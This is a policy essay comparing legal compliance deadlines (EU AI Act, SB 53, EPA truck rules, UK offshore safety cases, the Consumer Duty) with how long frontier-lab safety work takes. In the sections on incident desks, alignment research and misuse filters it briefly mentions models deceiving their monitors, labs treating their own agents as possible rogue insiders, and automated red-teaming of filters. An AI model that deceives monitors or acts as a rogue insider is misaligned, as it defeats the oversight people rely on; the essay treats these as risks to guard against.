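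The same law also set a new deadline for developers of image and video generators. From 2 December 2026, it bans AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people who have not consented. It also bans systems that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material and lack reasonable safeguards. Examples of suitable safeguards in Recital 12 include cleaning the training data, training a model to refuse, and filtering its output. Developers had 131 days from the law's publication to put such safeguards in place, far less than the lead time for the high-risk rules.

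### Trucks bought early to avoid an engine standard

A new standard usually applies only to products sold after a certain date, so buyers can buy the old version before then. The EPA's 2001 rule for heavy truck engines, which Navistar later struggled to meet, also required a 90% cut in soot starting with the 2007 model year. The agency expected the rule to add $3,230 to a truck's purchase price and $4,600 to its lifetime operating costs. Manufacturers and analysts predicted surcharges of $7,000 to $10,000, and some analysts advised trucking companies to buy early.

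To measure early buying, Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins (2017), in *Anticipation and Environmental Regulation*, used American sales of the heaviest class of truck from 1991 to 2015. They estimated how many trucks companies would normally buy in a given month, allowing for oil prices, economic output, the season and the year. They then compared actual sales with that estimate around July 2007, which they treat as the month the standard took effect.

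Companies bought about 4,450 more trucks a month than expected in the seven months before July 2007, and about 5,230 fewer a month than expected in the seven months after. The early increase was almost a third of average monthly sales, which were 14,367 trucks over the whole period. In total, companies bought about 31,000 extra trucks before July and about 37,000 fewer afterward. The difference between those totals is not statistically significant, so buyers seem to have changed when they bought trucks rather than how many.

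The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. When Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins used a five-month window on each side, their estimate of early buying fell to about 2,250 trucks a month, and with six months it rose to about 7,380. Oil prices were also changing sharply, which makes their influence hard to separate from that of the regulation. They also cite earlier work by Lam and Bausell, who found that truck production rose by about 20% in the six months before a 2002 standard.

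In *Setting the Record Straight on Clean Truck Standards*, NRDC, an environmental group that supports such standards, calls early buying a myth. It relies on a report by the consultancy ERM, which compared sales of heavy trucks with sales of cars and light trucks around four federal standards. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins had rejected light vehicles as a comparison because fuel prices and economic growth are unlikely to affect families buying cars and freight companies buying trucks in the same way. Their objection is reasonable, but it leaves them without a comparison group, so their result depends on how well their model predicts normal sales.

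Early buying does not necessarily make the air dirtier. More trucks on the road push down freight rates, so owners scrap their oldest and most polluting vehicles sooner. But companies later buy fewer of the clean new trucks because they already have enough. Whether pollution rises overall depends on how dirty the scrapped trucks were. To reduce the rush, Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins suggest phasing in a standard or giving credit for early compliance, so that the cost of a new truck does not jump on a single day.

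### Extra time for AI products already on sale

The EU gives three kinds of AI product extra time, on different terms.

| Product | Must be on the EU market before | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose model | 2 August 2025 | Until 2 August 2027 |
| System that generates text, images, audio or video | 2 August 2026 | Until 2 December 2026 to mark its output as AI-generated |
| High-risk system | 2 December 2027 (listed uses) or 2 August 2028 (products) | No end date if the design stays largely the same, but 2 August 2030 for systems meant for public authorities |

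The exemption for high-risk systems is the closest to the truck case, because it can last as long as the product does. According to Recital 39, a company that has sold just one unit before the date can go on selling the same model without extra certification. Postponing the rules therefore widened the exemption. Under the old date, a recruitment tool that first goes on sale in early 2027 would have had to comply from the start, but it can now stay outside the rules indefinitely if its developer does not change it much.

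An exempt older product loses its exemption if its design changes significantly, which gives a company a reason to put off improvements, including ones that would make the system safer. Similarly, truck owners tend to keep their old vehicles longer when a standard raises the price of new ones.

The extra time for marking content is much shorter. The law requires developers to mark AI-generated output so that software can detect it. The Commission proposed giving existing systems until 2 February 2027, and CCIA Europe asked for six months more. Lawmakers instead cut the period to four months, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI*. Morrison Foerster's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* had argued that all the Act's transparency duties should wait until the Commission published its guidelines and the related codes of practice, which were also late.

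A lab with a chatbot on sale in July 2026 had until 2 December to add the marking, while a new image generator launched that September needed it from the start. The extra time probably did little to help a lab that launched products every few months, because it had to build a marking system for its next product anyway and could then add it to the older ones.

### Model releases around 2 August 2025

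The exemption for general-purpose models was larger, because a lab got two more years to comply if it released a model on 1 August 2025 instead of the next day. If labs behaved like trucking companies, they would have released several models just before the date and few just after it. The table lists the main releases within two weeks of that date.

| Date in 2025 | Developer | Model | Days from 2 August |
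|---|---|---|---|
| 21–25 July | Alibaba | Updated Qwen3-235B models and Qwen3-Coder | 12 to 8 before |
| 28 July | Z.ai | GLM-4.5 | 5 before |
| 1 August | Google | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 1 before |
| 5 August | OpenAI | gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b | 3 after |
| 5 August | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1 | 3 after |
| 7 August | OpenAI | GPT-5 | 5 after |

The American labs did not generally hurry to beat the date. OpenAI could have gained a two-year exemption for GPT-5, its most important model of the year, by launching it a week earlier. It either could not finish in time or did not think the exemption was worth a rushed launch. The benefit was small in any case, because new models also had a grace period for the first year. Labs also usually replace their leading models well within two years, whereas a truck may stay on the road for decades.

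Google's release of Deep Think on 1 August is probably less suspicious than it looks, because a launch a week later might also have qualified for the extra time. Deep Think was a version of Gemini 2.5, which Google had released months earlier, and under the Commission's guidelines, further training by the same provider counts as part of the original model's lifecycle. The same reasoning could cover Claude Opus 4.1, an update to a model that Anthropic released in May.

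Six entries over four weeks are too few to rule out a smaller effect. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins could estimate normal monthly sales from almost 25 years of data, whereas the pace of AI releases changes too quickly for earlier summers to be a good guide. The choice of window also matters, since xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July, just outside it. Labs also watch each other, and OpenAI and Anthropic may have released models on the same day for reasons unrelated to EU regulation.

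Release dates also don't show how a lab prepared. A lab could have shortened its safety tests to launch in July, or held a finished model until August because its documents were not ready, and the table would look the same. Internal schedules would be better evidence, especially if they recorded when each model was ready and when the lab first offered it in the EU.

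## How have principles-based rules worked, with and without dates?

Lawmakers can set a deadline for a broad principle or write a precise rule without one. Precise rules often do have deadlines. American aircraft owners, for example, had to install a particular kind of transmitter by 1 January 2020.

| | New work due by a named day | No completion date |
|---|---|---|
| **Specific rule** | ADS-B: install the transmitter by 1 January 2020 | EU AI Act: notify the Commission within two weeks when a model's training passes the computing threshold |
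| **Principle** | UK Consumer Duty: deliver good outcomes for retail customers from 31 July 2023 | UK bank supervision before 2008: run the bank with care and adequate risk controls |

The duties in the right-hand column also have effective dates, but they don't require every company to finish something new by a particular day. The British principles, for example, had applied for years when the banking crisis began.

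### What it costs to be specific

A specific rule takes more work to write than a broad standard because lawmakers have to work out the right behavior in advance. Under a broad standard, each company has to work out what the standard requires, and so does the authority that later judges the company. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, therefore favors specific rules for questions that many people will need answered often.

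Suppose a specific rule costs $10 million to write and $100,000 each time somebody applies it, while a standard costs $1 million to write and $1 million to apply. The rule costs $9 million more to write but saves $900,000 per use, so the two break even after ten uses. If frontier labs together release 20 models a year, and a specific rule on testing is applied once to each, the rule has to stay usable for six months to pay for itself. If new models make it obsolete sooner, the standard would have been cheaper.

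Kaplow also expects people to follow a specific rule more closely, because they can find out what it requires before they act. This advantage depends on timing as well as detail. In *General Characteristics of Rules*, Kaplow (2012) separates how precise a law is from when its content is decided, since an authority can give a very detailed answer after companies have already acted. This timing matters more when a law has an effective date. Labs in the EU got their Code of Practice 23 days before their duties began, whereas British financial companies got the Consumer Duty's rules and guidance a year ahead.

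### Principles and weak supervision

If a law leaves the method to the company, somebody has to judge whether the method is good enough. *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation* (Black, 2008) examines how the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then Britain's main financial regulator, tried to regulate this way. Black argues that the approach works only if the regulator communicates its goals clearly, enforces them predictably and deals with companies that want to do more than the minimum. Above all, the regulator and the companies have to trust each other. Principles can help build that trust, but they also depend on it from the start.

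Principles-based rules can make one company overcautious because it doesn't know what the regulator will accept, while another does as little as it can get away with. A regulator may also hold back when it has little political support for tough enforcement. Much then depends on companies' own compliance departments, and Black cites research suggesting that these are the least developed part of financial institutions' internal controls.

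In September 2007, customers of the mortgage bank Northern Rock queued to withdraw their savings after it needed emergency funding from the Bank of England. Black quotes a parliamentary committee's finding that the FSA had "systematically failed in its duty as a regulator" to keep the bank from endangering the wider financial system.

Northern Rock is better evidence against weak supervision than against principles. The committee criticized the FSA's risk-based model, which concentrated supervision where the risks seemed greatest. British banks also had plenty of specific rules, since the FSA's handbook still ran to several thousand pages. American state insurance regulators blamed an earlier crisis, among savings and loan institutions, on a move to principles. Black doubts that detailed rules would avoid most of the problems. Politicians lost interest in principles-based regulation anyway,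 and two years later Black (2010) charted its decline in *The Rise, Fall and Fate of Principles Based Regulation*.

A single compliance date would probably not have saved Northern Rock. The bank's dependence on short-term borrowing grew over several years, so the FSA needed to check the bank repeatedly.

Black calls a regime "formal" if its rulebook contains principles but the regulator does not supervise companies according to them. The EU's rules for general-purpose models were close to this until August 2026, when the AI Office's powers to investigate began.

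### Offshore safety cases: a principle with a hard deadline

On 6 July 1988, explosions and fires destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, recommended that every offshore installation have a safety case, a reasoned argument that it is safe. The resulting law required operators to reduce the risk from major accidents to the lowest reasonably practicable level, and to show the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, how they would do so. It did not list the equipment they had to install.

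Operators knew the approximate timetable before the law existed. Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. SPELLS OUT TIMETABLE FOR SAFETY RULES* reported that they would get six months to submit their safety cases once the rules were in force, and that a final deadline would follow, probably in 1995. The government made *The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* in November 1992, and they came into force on 31 May 1993. Operators had to submit a case for each existing installation by 30 November 1993. After 30 November 1995, they could not run an installation unless HSE had accepted its case.

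Almost everyone met the first deadline. HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) reports that all 216 safety cases arrived on time, but Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. PRESSING CAMPAIGN TO IMPROVE OFFSHORE SAFETY* mentions one from Norway that came a day late. No operator asked for an exemption, according to Hansard (1995), the official record of Parliament.

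The backlog built up at the regulator. HSE had planned to finish assessing 118 cases by 31 March 1995 but had finished 92 and accepted 89, fewer than six a month since the submission deadline. Baily (1996), in *Offshore Northern Europe U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges*, reports that HSE had accepted all 225 cases for existing installations by 30 November 1995 and refused none, so it must have accepted 136 in the eight months after March, or 17 a month.

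American drug reviewers also bunched their approvals just before a deadline. HSE had a strong reason to finish, because a working platform without an accepted safety case would have had to shut down. Neither HSE nor Baily, who worked there as an inspector, compares the late acceptances with the early ones, so it is unclear whether the assessors became less demanding.

HSE could accept so many cases partly because operators did not have to finish the engineering by the same date. Baily explains that there was too little time to make every improvement, so HSE accepted many cases based on a promised program of work. These promises were binding, since failing to comply with an accepted safety case was an offense. By 1996, the industry was trying to cut costs, and operators were proposing alternatives to some of the measures they had promised. HSE's inspectors had to assess these proposals and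 check whether operators were delivering the rest.

### Did the safety cases make platforms safer?

HSE analyzed 13 installations whose safety cases contained enough figures. The operators' risk estimates added up to four expected deaths a year before the planned improvements and 1.19 afterwards, a reduction of about 70%. Three older platforms accounted for 82% of the reduction. These were forecasts that assumed operators would complete the promised work. HSE also thought that other laws, new technology and the companies' own reaction to the disaster had probably contributed to the reduction. A year later, Baily cited HSE's evaluation for an estimate that the regime had already cut average individual risk by about 70%, which is a stronger claim than forecasts for 13 installations can support.

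HSE's assessors wrote to operators about 588 serious issues by March 1995. In a limited sample of cases, about 10% of their notes led to tangible changes in engineering or management, and the rest led to a clearer explanation or more information. HSE argues that operators prepared more carefully because they expected scrutiny, and that this indirect effect may have been at least as large. The argument is plausible, but nobody could measure the indirect effect.

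Researchers from Aberdeen University also surveyed managers at 21 companies for the evaluation. Most supported safety cases in principle, but many found the process bureaucratic. One complained of having to write separate cases for installations of identical design. Kaplow's argument applies here, since a specific rule for that design would have spared the company the repetition.

Onshore project teams and consultants wrote many of the safety cases. Baily warns that the consultants left once HSE had accepted a case and that workers found the documents hard to relate to their daily jobs. He also warns that practice offshore could easily drift from what the operator had promised. Of 1,102 workers who answered a questionnaire, 72% said the requirement made them more confident that somebody was managing the risks. Yet almost a quarter believed that a safety case was a set of instructions from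 HSE, when the operator wrote it.

Operators made physical changes as well as writing documents. Baily reports that the industry spent between £2.3 billion and £2.6 billion carrying out all of Cullen's recommendations, about 80% of it on hardware. The safety case rules accounted for £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion of the total.

Much of the work probably began before there was a legal date. Nine of the 21 companies said that the regulations had directly influenced their safety management systems. Of the other twelve, ten named the Cullen report, which came out two years before the regulations. HSE notes that some companies were probably anticipating the law, so the date may have helped prompt this earlier work too.

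### The Consumer Duty: a broad principle with two dates

In July 2022 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which had taken over part of the FSA's role, published the Consumer Duty. It requires financial companies to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, including fair value, products that meet their needs, clear information and adequate support. The duty applied from 31 July 2023 to products open for sale or renewal, and from 31 July 2024 to closed products, those that existing customers still hold but new customers cannot buy.

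The FCA also set earlier milestones. Boards had to approve a plan by the end of October 2022, and companies that design products had to finish reviewing them and pass information to distributors by the end of April 2023. The regulator could therefore look for problems while companies still had time to fix them, which American railroad regulators had struggled to do.

The FCA requested plans from around 60 of the largest companies. The FCA's *Consumer Duty implementation plans* (2023) found that many had organized extensive work programs, but others had considered the requirements superficially or were too confident that their existing policies were sufficient. One board approved its plan without discussion. Some companies expected to make quick, partial fixes by the deadline and fuller ones afterwards. The FCA listed this under good practice, much as HSE had accepted safety cases that promised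 later improvements.

Ipsos' *Consumer Duty* (2023) surveyed 1,230 companies between 16 March and 9 May 2023. The table shows how many had finished each step, leaving out companies that said it did not apply to them.

| Step | Completed | In progress | Not started |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominate somebody to oversee the work | 69% | 22% | 9% |
| Identify the target market for each product | 48% | 42% | 10% |
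| Develop an implementation plan | 47% | 43% | 11% |
| Assess the needs of vulnerable customers | 39% | 51% | 10% |
| Assess the customer's experience from start to finish | 27% | 62% | 11% |
| Discuss the requirements with other companies in the supply chain | 14% | 67% | 19% |
| Make sure supply-chain partners have the information they need | 10% | 69% | 20% |

Companies had usually put someone in charge but had made much less progress on work that involved other businesses. Even so, the FCA's *Consumer Duty firm survey* (2023) reports that 64% expected to comply fully by the deadline and another 23% expected to meet most of the requirements, while 7% either expected to have significant work left or had not started. The survey focused on sectors that seemed less prepared and left out banks, so it probably makes the industry look less ready than it was. But it relied on companies' own judgment,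 and under a broad principle a company can easily believe it complies when the regulator would disagree.

Some companies had made real changes by the following winter. The FCA's *Consumer Duty implementation* (2024) describes companies that lowered interest rates on certain loans, removed charges or waived fees they could not justify. Others had repackaged old data or were waiting to see whether the regulator would intervene, and some customers were still paying for annual reviews they never received. In a separate survey that the FCA cites, 69% of stockbrokers had identified no vulnerable customers, although the regulator estimates that half of the population will be vulnerable at some point.

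Results were also mixed among payments companies. Shapes First's *Is your house in order?* reports that the FCA rated just over half of the 23 it reviewed as satisfactory. Linklaters' *On Consumer Duty, some inspiration*, a law firm's commentary on a review of retail banks, points out that many of the FCA's criticisms concerned a lack of evidence rather than the banks' conduct. A bank that treats its customers well may still have to document much more, because a broad outcome is harder for a regulator to check than whether an aircraft has a transmitter.

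### Few direct comparisons

These cases cannot show how the same companies would have behaved under a specific rule or without a date. Much of the evidence comes from the regulators that ran the schemes. The penalties also differed greatly. An oil company could lose the right to run a platform, but a financial company with unfinished work could usually keep trading while it caught up.

The closest evidence to a direct comparison comes from the oil industry. In 1989, a specific rule required operators to fit emergency shutdown valves on pipelines, and broader safety case rules followed a few years later. In the Aberdeen survey, most managers called the engineering changes after the disaster important but thought the changes in attitudes, procedures and safety management mattered more. This is only their opinion, and the second set of changes built on the first. A better study would compare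 similar companies doing the same safety work under the two kinds of rule, but few have done so.

### Starting with principles for frontier AI

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends that governments begin by requiring frontier labs to follow broad principles, such as reducing risks to an acceptable level. Governments would add more specific rules as good practices emerge and regulators gain expertise. Some requirements could be specific from the start, such as the categories of information that labs report about their models. While the rules are still broad, regulators and outside experts would supervise the labs closely, and some officials might work permanently in the labs' offices.

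The proposal assumes that the risks are poorly understood and change quickly, that many safety practices are new, and that labs are best placed to improve them. It also assumes that regulators lack expertise and information, and that they can judge a lab's practices better than they can write detailed rules. Finally, it assumes that labs' incentives differ from the public interest and that labs can cope with legal uncertainty. Schuett and colleagues accept that more specific rules might be better if these assumptions are wrong.

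The EU has come closest to following the plan proposed by Schuett and colleagues. They wanted close supervision from the beginning, but the EU's principles applied a year before its powers to investigate did. California left the strength of safeguards almost entirely to the labs, without the close supervision that the plan relies on to correct for the labs' incentives.

The move toward specific rules has barely begun. The requirements American states have added since SB 53, such as the yearly audit in Illinois, mostly concern who checks a lab and what it must disclose. None specifies which tests a model must pass. This may be sensible while the tests are still changing. But Schuett and colleagues tie this shift toward specific rules to progress in safety practice and regulatory expertise, not to a date, so a lab cannot plan for it as it can for the Illinois audit.

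The assumption that labs can handle uncertainty has so far been hard to test. Companies covered by the EU's high-risk rules said they needed technical standards before they could comply, and lawmakers gave them more time. But many of those companies are much smaller than a frontier lab and have fewer lawyers and engineers to interpret a vague requirement.

Schuett and colleagues also suggest that labs might have to submit a safety case before they deploy a new model. British oil companies had to submit one for each new installation at the design stage, and HSE found that some arrived too late for its assessment to have much effect on the project. Operators could not describe a design in detail until they had made most of the decisions, so detailed cases almost always came late. A lab would have the same problem, because testers need a nearly finished model, and by then changing the training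 is expensive. A regulator could ask for a short outline before training and the full case before release, but it would need enough staff to read both, and HSE had trouble keeping up with one case per platform.

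## Which safety work can a lab finish before a legal date?

A frontier lab can write a safety framework or open a reporting channel in a few months. A first set of strong misuse filters can take a year or more, and protecting model weights from the most capable states will probably take several. SB 53 gave labs 94 days, which was therefore enough time for the documents and channels the law requires, but not for much of the engineering that a framework describes.

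Labs rarely publish how long their safety work takes, so most of the evidence comes from the dates on their policies, Anthropic's log of its safety goals, and outside research on security.

### Frameworks, reporting channels and tests

Google DeepMind (2024) published its first framework on 17 May 2024 and aimed to implement it fully by early 2025, about eight months later. The second version followed on 4 February 2025 (Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety*). Revisions can be much quicker. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four updates in the 134 days after version 3.0 came out in February 2026. A lab writing its first framework now can also draw on many examples. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) counted at least 12 companies with one.

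No lab seems to have published how long it took to set up an incident-reporting desk. The desk needs a definition of an incident, someone with the authority to report one, and staff on call at night, because SB 53 allows only 24 hours to report when lives are at risk. Most companies with ordinary computer security already have part of this, but recognizing incidents specific to AI, such as a model deceiving its monitors, is new and takes people who know the model well.

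SB 53 also requires large developers to give employees an anonymous way to report dangers. At Anthropic, staff can choose among several recipients, including an executive who does not report to the officer in charge of the safety policy, and the board receives an update every quarter. A lab should be able to set up such a channel in weeks, since the work is mostly choosing recipients and writing rules.

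Tests for dangerous capabilities take longer if the lab has to invent them first. Anthropic promises to publish a risk analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones. This suggests a lab with working tests can assess a model in a month or two, although some of the testing must happen before the 30 days begin.

Anthropic's work on red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat a model's safeguards, shows that a test can take months to build but only days to run. In February 2026 the company set itself the goal of building an automated system that could find weaknesses in its misuse filters at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders in its bounty program. Anthropic met the goal 229 days later, according to its *Previous goals*. The system attacked three generations of filters with eight questions about biological weapons. It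 beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations and matched it in the other. Each round took 24 to 48 hours, compared with weeks or months for the bounties, so Anthropic can now repeat this test shortly before a release.

### Misuse filters and internal monitoring

Anthropic first described its ASL-3 standard, a set of protections against misuse and theft, in September 2023 and activated it 20 months later, in May 2025. The company didn't work on the standard's filters continuously throughout, so 20 months is closer to an upper limit on how long they took than a measurement. But the work involved more than training a filter. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), stressed how much effort the ASL-3 protections had required.

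OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also added stronger safeguards by November 2025, because their tests could not rule out that new models could help someone make a biological weapon. Updating a filter is faster than building the first one. Anthropic's bounties covered three generations of filters in less than five months.

Monitoring a lab's internal use of AI is slow because the records are scattered across many systems. Anthropic wants to collect records of all its critical AI development in one place and use AI to search them for security threats and for worrying behavior by employees or models. Its roadmap already listed this goal in May 2026, with a target of 1 January 2027, so the company expected the work to take at least eight months. A lab can monitor its riskiest systems first and add the others later.

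### Protecting model weights

The American research organization RAND (2024) interviewed about 30 experts and defined five security levels for model weights. Each level includes all the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Weights stored only on servers, outside security reviews |
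| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Restricted software for using the weights, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Leading state hackers in most of their standard operations | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four layers |
| SL5 | The most capable states in most of their top-priority operations | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight layers |

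RAND wrote that some of the work for SL5 might take years and that nobody could achieve the level at the time, but it did not estimate how many months each level takes. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but were deeply divided about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

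Two years later, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) set out a draft plan for SL5. It concentrates on work that labs must plan years ahead, such as constructing secure buildings, buying hardware and vetting staff. The task force behind it, which includes security engineers from frontier labs, wants labs to be ready by 2028 or 2029 to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to.

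Some of this work depends on chipmakers. In 2024 the experts RAND consulted thought confidential computing, which protects data while a chip processes it, was feasible in the near term. By March 2026 commercial AI chips had some of the necessary features, but Thiergart and colleagues found that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still relied on the host computer's processor for part of the protection. Chipmakers also did not claim to protect against physical attacks. A lab has to ask for such features while the manufacturer is designing the chip. If it asks too late, hiring more engineers just before a legal date will not make up for the delay.

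The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise expects that securing hardware supply chains and facilities would take years. Labs do not publish their current security levels, but in a talk called *Security*, the SL5 task force's lead guessed that most frontier labs were just finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, with a few starting on parts of SL4. Google DeepMind's standard for misuse risks is in the same range. In April 2026 the company adopted a "Security Level 2+", which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals to RAND's SL2, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

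RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the security levels to techniques for improving AI systems, which an employee can give away in a short conversation.

### Alignment research

A lab can finish assessing one model by a legal date, but the underlying alignment research, which tries to make models reliably act as their developers intend, has no completion date. Google DeepMind accepts that researchers may never fully solve alignment and plans to treat its own AI agents as potential rogue insiders, according to Fortune's *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI* (2026).

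Deadlines can still affect which methods a lab uses. In February 2026, Anthropic was highly confident that it could carry out its usual alignment assessments, which examine how a model behaves. It was only moderately confident that it could add useful evidence from interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations, and warned that this work on a new model might not be ready by its release. If a report is due at release, the lab will have to rely on methods it can finish by then.

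### Planning backwards from SB 53

Suppose a large lab already has a voluntary framework and begins work on SB 53 on 29 September 2025, the day the governor signs it. All the durations in this example are assumptions. The lab allows two weeks for final approval and publication, so the text must be final by 18 December. Lawyers and engineers need four weeks to check every statement against what the lab does, so they need a full draft by 20 November. Drafting takes five weeks, so it must start by 16 October. The work takes 77 days in total, which leaves 17 days to spare before 1 January.

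Setting up the incident desk takes eight weeks, so the lab could start on 6 November and still open it on time. But the framework has to explain how the lab responds to incidents, so somebody must design the desk before the draft is complete on 20 November. The lab would do better to start both in October.

The table applies the same method to other work. The longer lead time is what labs would have had if the governor had signed the law a year earlier and the effective date had still been 1 January 2026.

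| Work | Assumed duration | With 94 days | With 365 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapt an existing framework | 77 days | 17 days to spare | 288 to spare |
| Write a first framework | 112 days | 18 days late | 253 to spare |
| Set up an incident desk | 56 days | 38 to spare | 309 to spare |
| Open a whistleblower channel | 42 days | 52 to spare | 323 to spare |
| Run existing capability tests on one model | 42 days | 52 to spare | 323 to spare |
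| Update an existing misuse filter | 60 days | 34 to spare | 305 to spare |
| Build a new capability test | 180 days | 86 late | 185 to spare |
| Build a first strong misuse filter | 300 days | 206 late | 65 to spare |
| Monitor all internal AI development | 300 days | 206 late | 65 to spare |
| Reach SL3 from SL2 | 540 days | 446 late | 175 late |
| Reach SL5 | 1,000 days | 906 late | 635 late |
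| Alignment research | No reliable estimate | – | – |

In 94 days, the lab can finish the legal documents and channels and improve its existing tests and filters, but it can only describe the remaining safety work. For example, a lab that has not reached SL3 by January can still comply by accurately describing its weaker protection, but it cannot present planned controls as if they already worked.

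A lab can build the filter and the monitoring system within a year, but only if it starts early. Each takes 300 days, so work has to begin by 7 March 2025, and a lab that waited three months for guidance would finish late. The two projects may also need the same engineers. If one team has to build them in sequence, they will take 600 days, and the lab can finish only one by the effective date.

Even a year is not enough for the harder security levels. RAND generally recommends completing one level before investing in the next, but a lab that needs to move up several levels in a few years may have to start the slowest measures while it is still working on lower levels. A legal date encourages this early start only if the law also requires an early step, as Congress did when it required railroads to install their hardware two years before the final deadline. SB 53 has no such milestone for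 security.

### Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap

In early 2026, when Anthropic replaced several earlier commitments in its Responsible Scaling Policy, it began publishing target dates for some of its slower safety work in a Frontier Safety Roadmap. The roadmap is voluntary, and Anthropic describes its goals as ambitious but achievable. The company promises to report any goals it misses in its Risk Reports, which come out every three to six months. It hopes the public dates will act as a "forcing function" that helps departments with different priorities coordinate and finish the work.

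The table gives the position on 19 October 2026, the latest entry in Anthropic's log of updates.

| Goal | Target date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Choose and start long-term security projects | 1 April 2026 | Complete by 2 April |
| Report on how long to keep customer data | 1 April 2026 | Complete on 29 March |
| First phase of a small, highly secure research environment | 15 May 2026, later 30 September | "Broadly achieved", but with little work on physical security |
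| Prototype for checking which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Complete |
| Policy proposals for governments | 1 July 2026 | Complete by 8 July |
| Keep training in line with Claude's constitution | 1 October 2026 | Partly done, then retired |
| Automated red-teaming of misuse filters | 1 January 2027 | Complete on 6 October 2026 |
| Automated investigation of attacks | 1 January 2027 | Open |
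| Monitor all critical AI development | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Broad improvement in security | 1 July 2027 | Open, with more work added in October |
| Proposal on evaluators inside labs | 15 December 2026 | Open, added in October |
| Proposal on the pace of AI development | 15 January 2027 | Open, added in October |

Anthropic met most of the goals that had fallen due, although the easiest ones only required it to choose projects or write a report. Ten days before the first phase of its secure research environment was due, it postponed the work by four and a half months. It said it wanted to put the staff and money into its broad security goal, which it expected to reduce risk more. Early discussions had also made it doubt that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it was more optimistic and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon.

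The constitution goal is harder to grade. Claude's constitution is Anthropic's public description of how its models should behave. The company kept the document up to date and used interpretability in its assessments, but did less red-teaming of its alignment arguments than it had intended. It also stopped routinely checking samples of its training data, because these checks had found nothing that existing reviews missed. That is a sensible reason to stop, but a fixed legal duty might have forced the company to continue. Anthropic then retired the goal without setting a new date for alignment work.

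It also decided in May not to set another dated goal for data retention because it thought other internal processes would keep the project moving. Both decisions would have been harder if a law had set the date.

Outsiders disagree about how much the roadmap achieves. Williams and Freund think it makes Anthropic's progress easier to judge, but point out that the company sets its own goals and grades itself. They would have liked a minimum commitment of staff or investment. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz called the roadmap mostly very high level, with some good details. For example, its security goal is broad. Anthropic promises to complete a "strong majority" of a list of improvements, but has redacted parts of the public roadmap, though employees and the board can see the full version.

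### Target dates and forecasts of AI progress

Anthropic does not cite a legal deadline as the reason for any of its target dates. Three of the original goals were due on 1 January 2027, the day New York's law and part of the Illinois law take effect, but neither law requires a lab to automate its red-teaming or attack investigations. New Year's Day is also a common choice for a deadline. The monitoring goal could help Anthropic detect incidents that it has to report, so it overlaps a little with legal compliance.

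Anthropic instead ties the roadmap to a forecast. It thinks it plausible that AI could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, and it expects to have met most of its goals by then. But the broad security goal is not due until July 2027. If the forecast is right, Anthropic could have such systems months before it finishes the security work it prioritized in May.

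A company should move a forecast-based target when the forecast changes, whereas only lawmakers can move a legal date. This flexibility makes the voluntary target more useful if AI progresses faster than expected, but it also gives the company more freedom to delay. Anthropic says it will try to avoid weakening a goal just because it could not do the work, but outsiders have only its explanation to judge by.

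### Dated plans at other labs

Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta do not seem to have published a comparable list of dated safety goals and results. Google DeepMind aimed to implement its first framework by early 2025, but its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is organized around capability levels, so its safeguards have no calendar deadline.

OpenAI's most prominent target dates are for capabilities. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, announced plans for an AI "research intern" by September 2026 and a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* also lists an automated researcher as the first of its three main goals.

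These dates are hard to reconcile with the SL5 timetable. Thiergart and colleagues designed the standard mainly for labs close to fully automating AI research. Activating SL5 can take up to six months, so a lab that needs all six would have to start by September 2027 to have it in place by March 2028. If the option to activate it becomes available only at the start of 2029, OpenAI could have its automated researcher for more than a year before reaching that level of security.

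### Does compliance take staff from slower work?

There is no direct public evidence that a frontier lab has moved people from long-term safety work to legal compliance. The closest case is Anthropic's decision in May 2026 to postpone its secure research environment. It shows that safety projects compete for the same resources, but Anthropic moved the resources to other security work and did not mention a law. In October it said it had also neglected physical security in that project "in favor of other work", which it did not specify.

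The reporting burden likely depends on the size of the lab's safety team. Suppose, for illustration, that a lab writes four quarterly risk summaries and six release reports a year, and each takes four specialists three weeks. That is 120 specialist-weeks, or about 2.6 full-time staff at 46 working weeks a year. This work would take up about a quarter of a ten-person team's time, but less than 3% of a 100-person team's. The burden would be heavier if all the reports depended on the same two or three experts.

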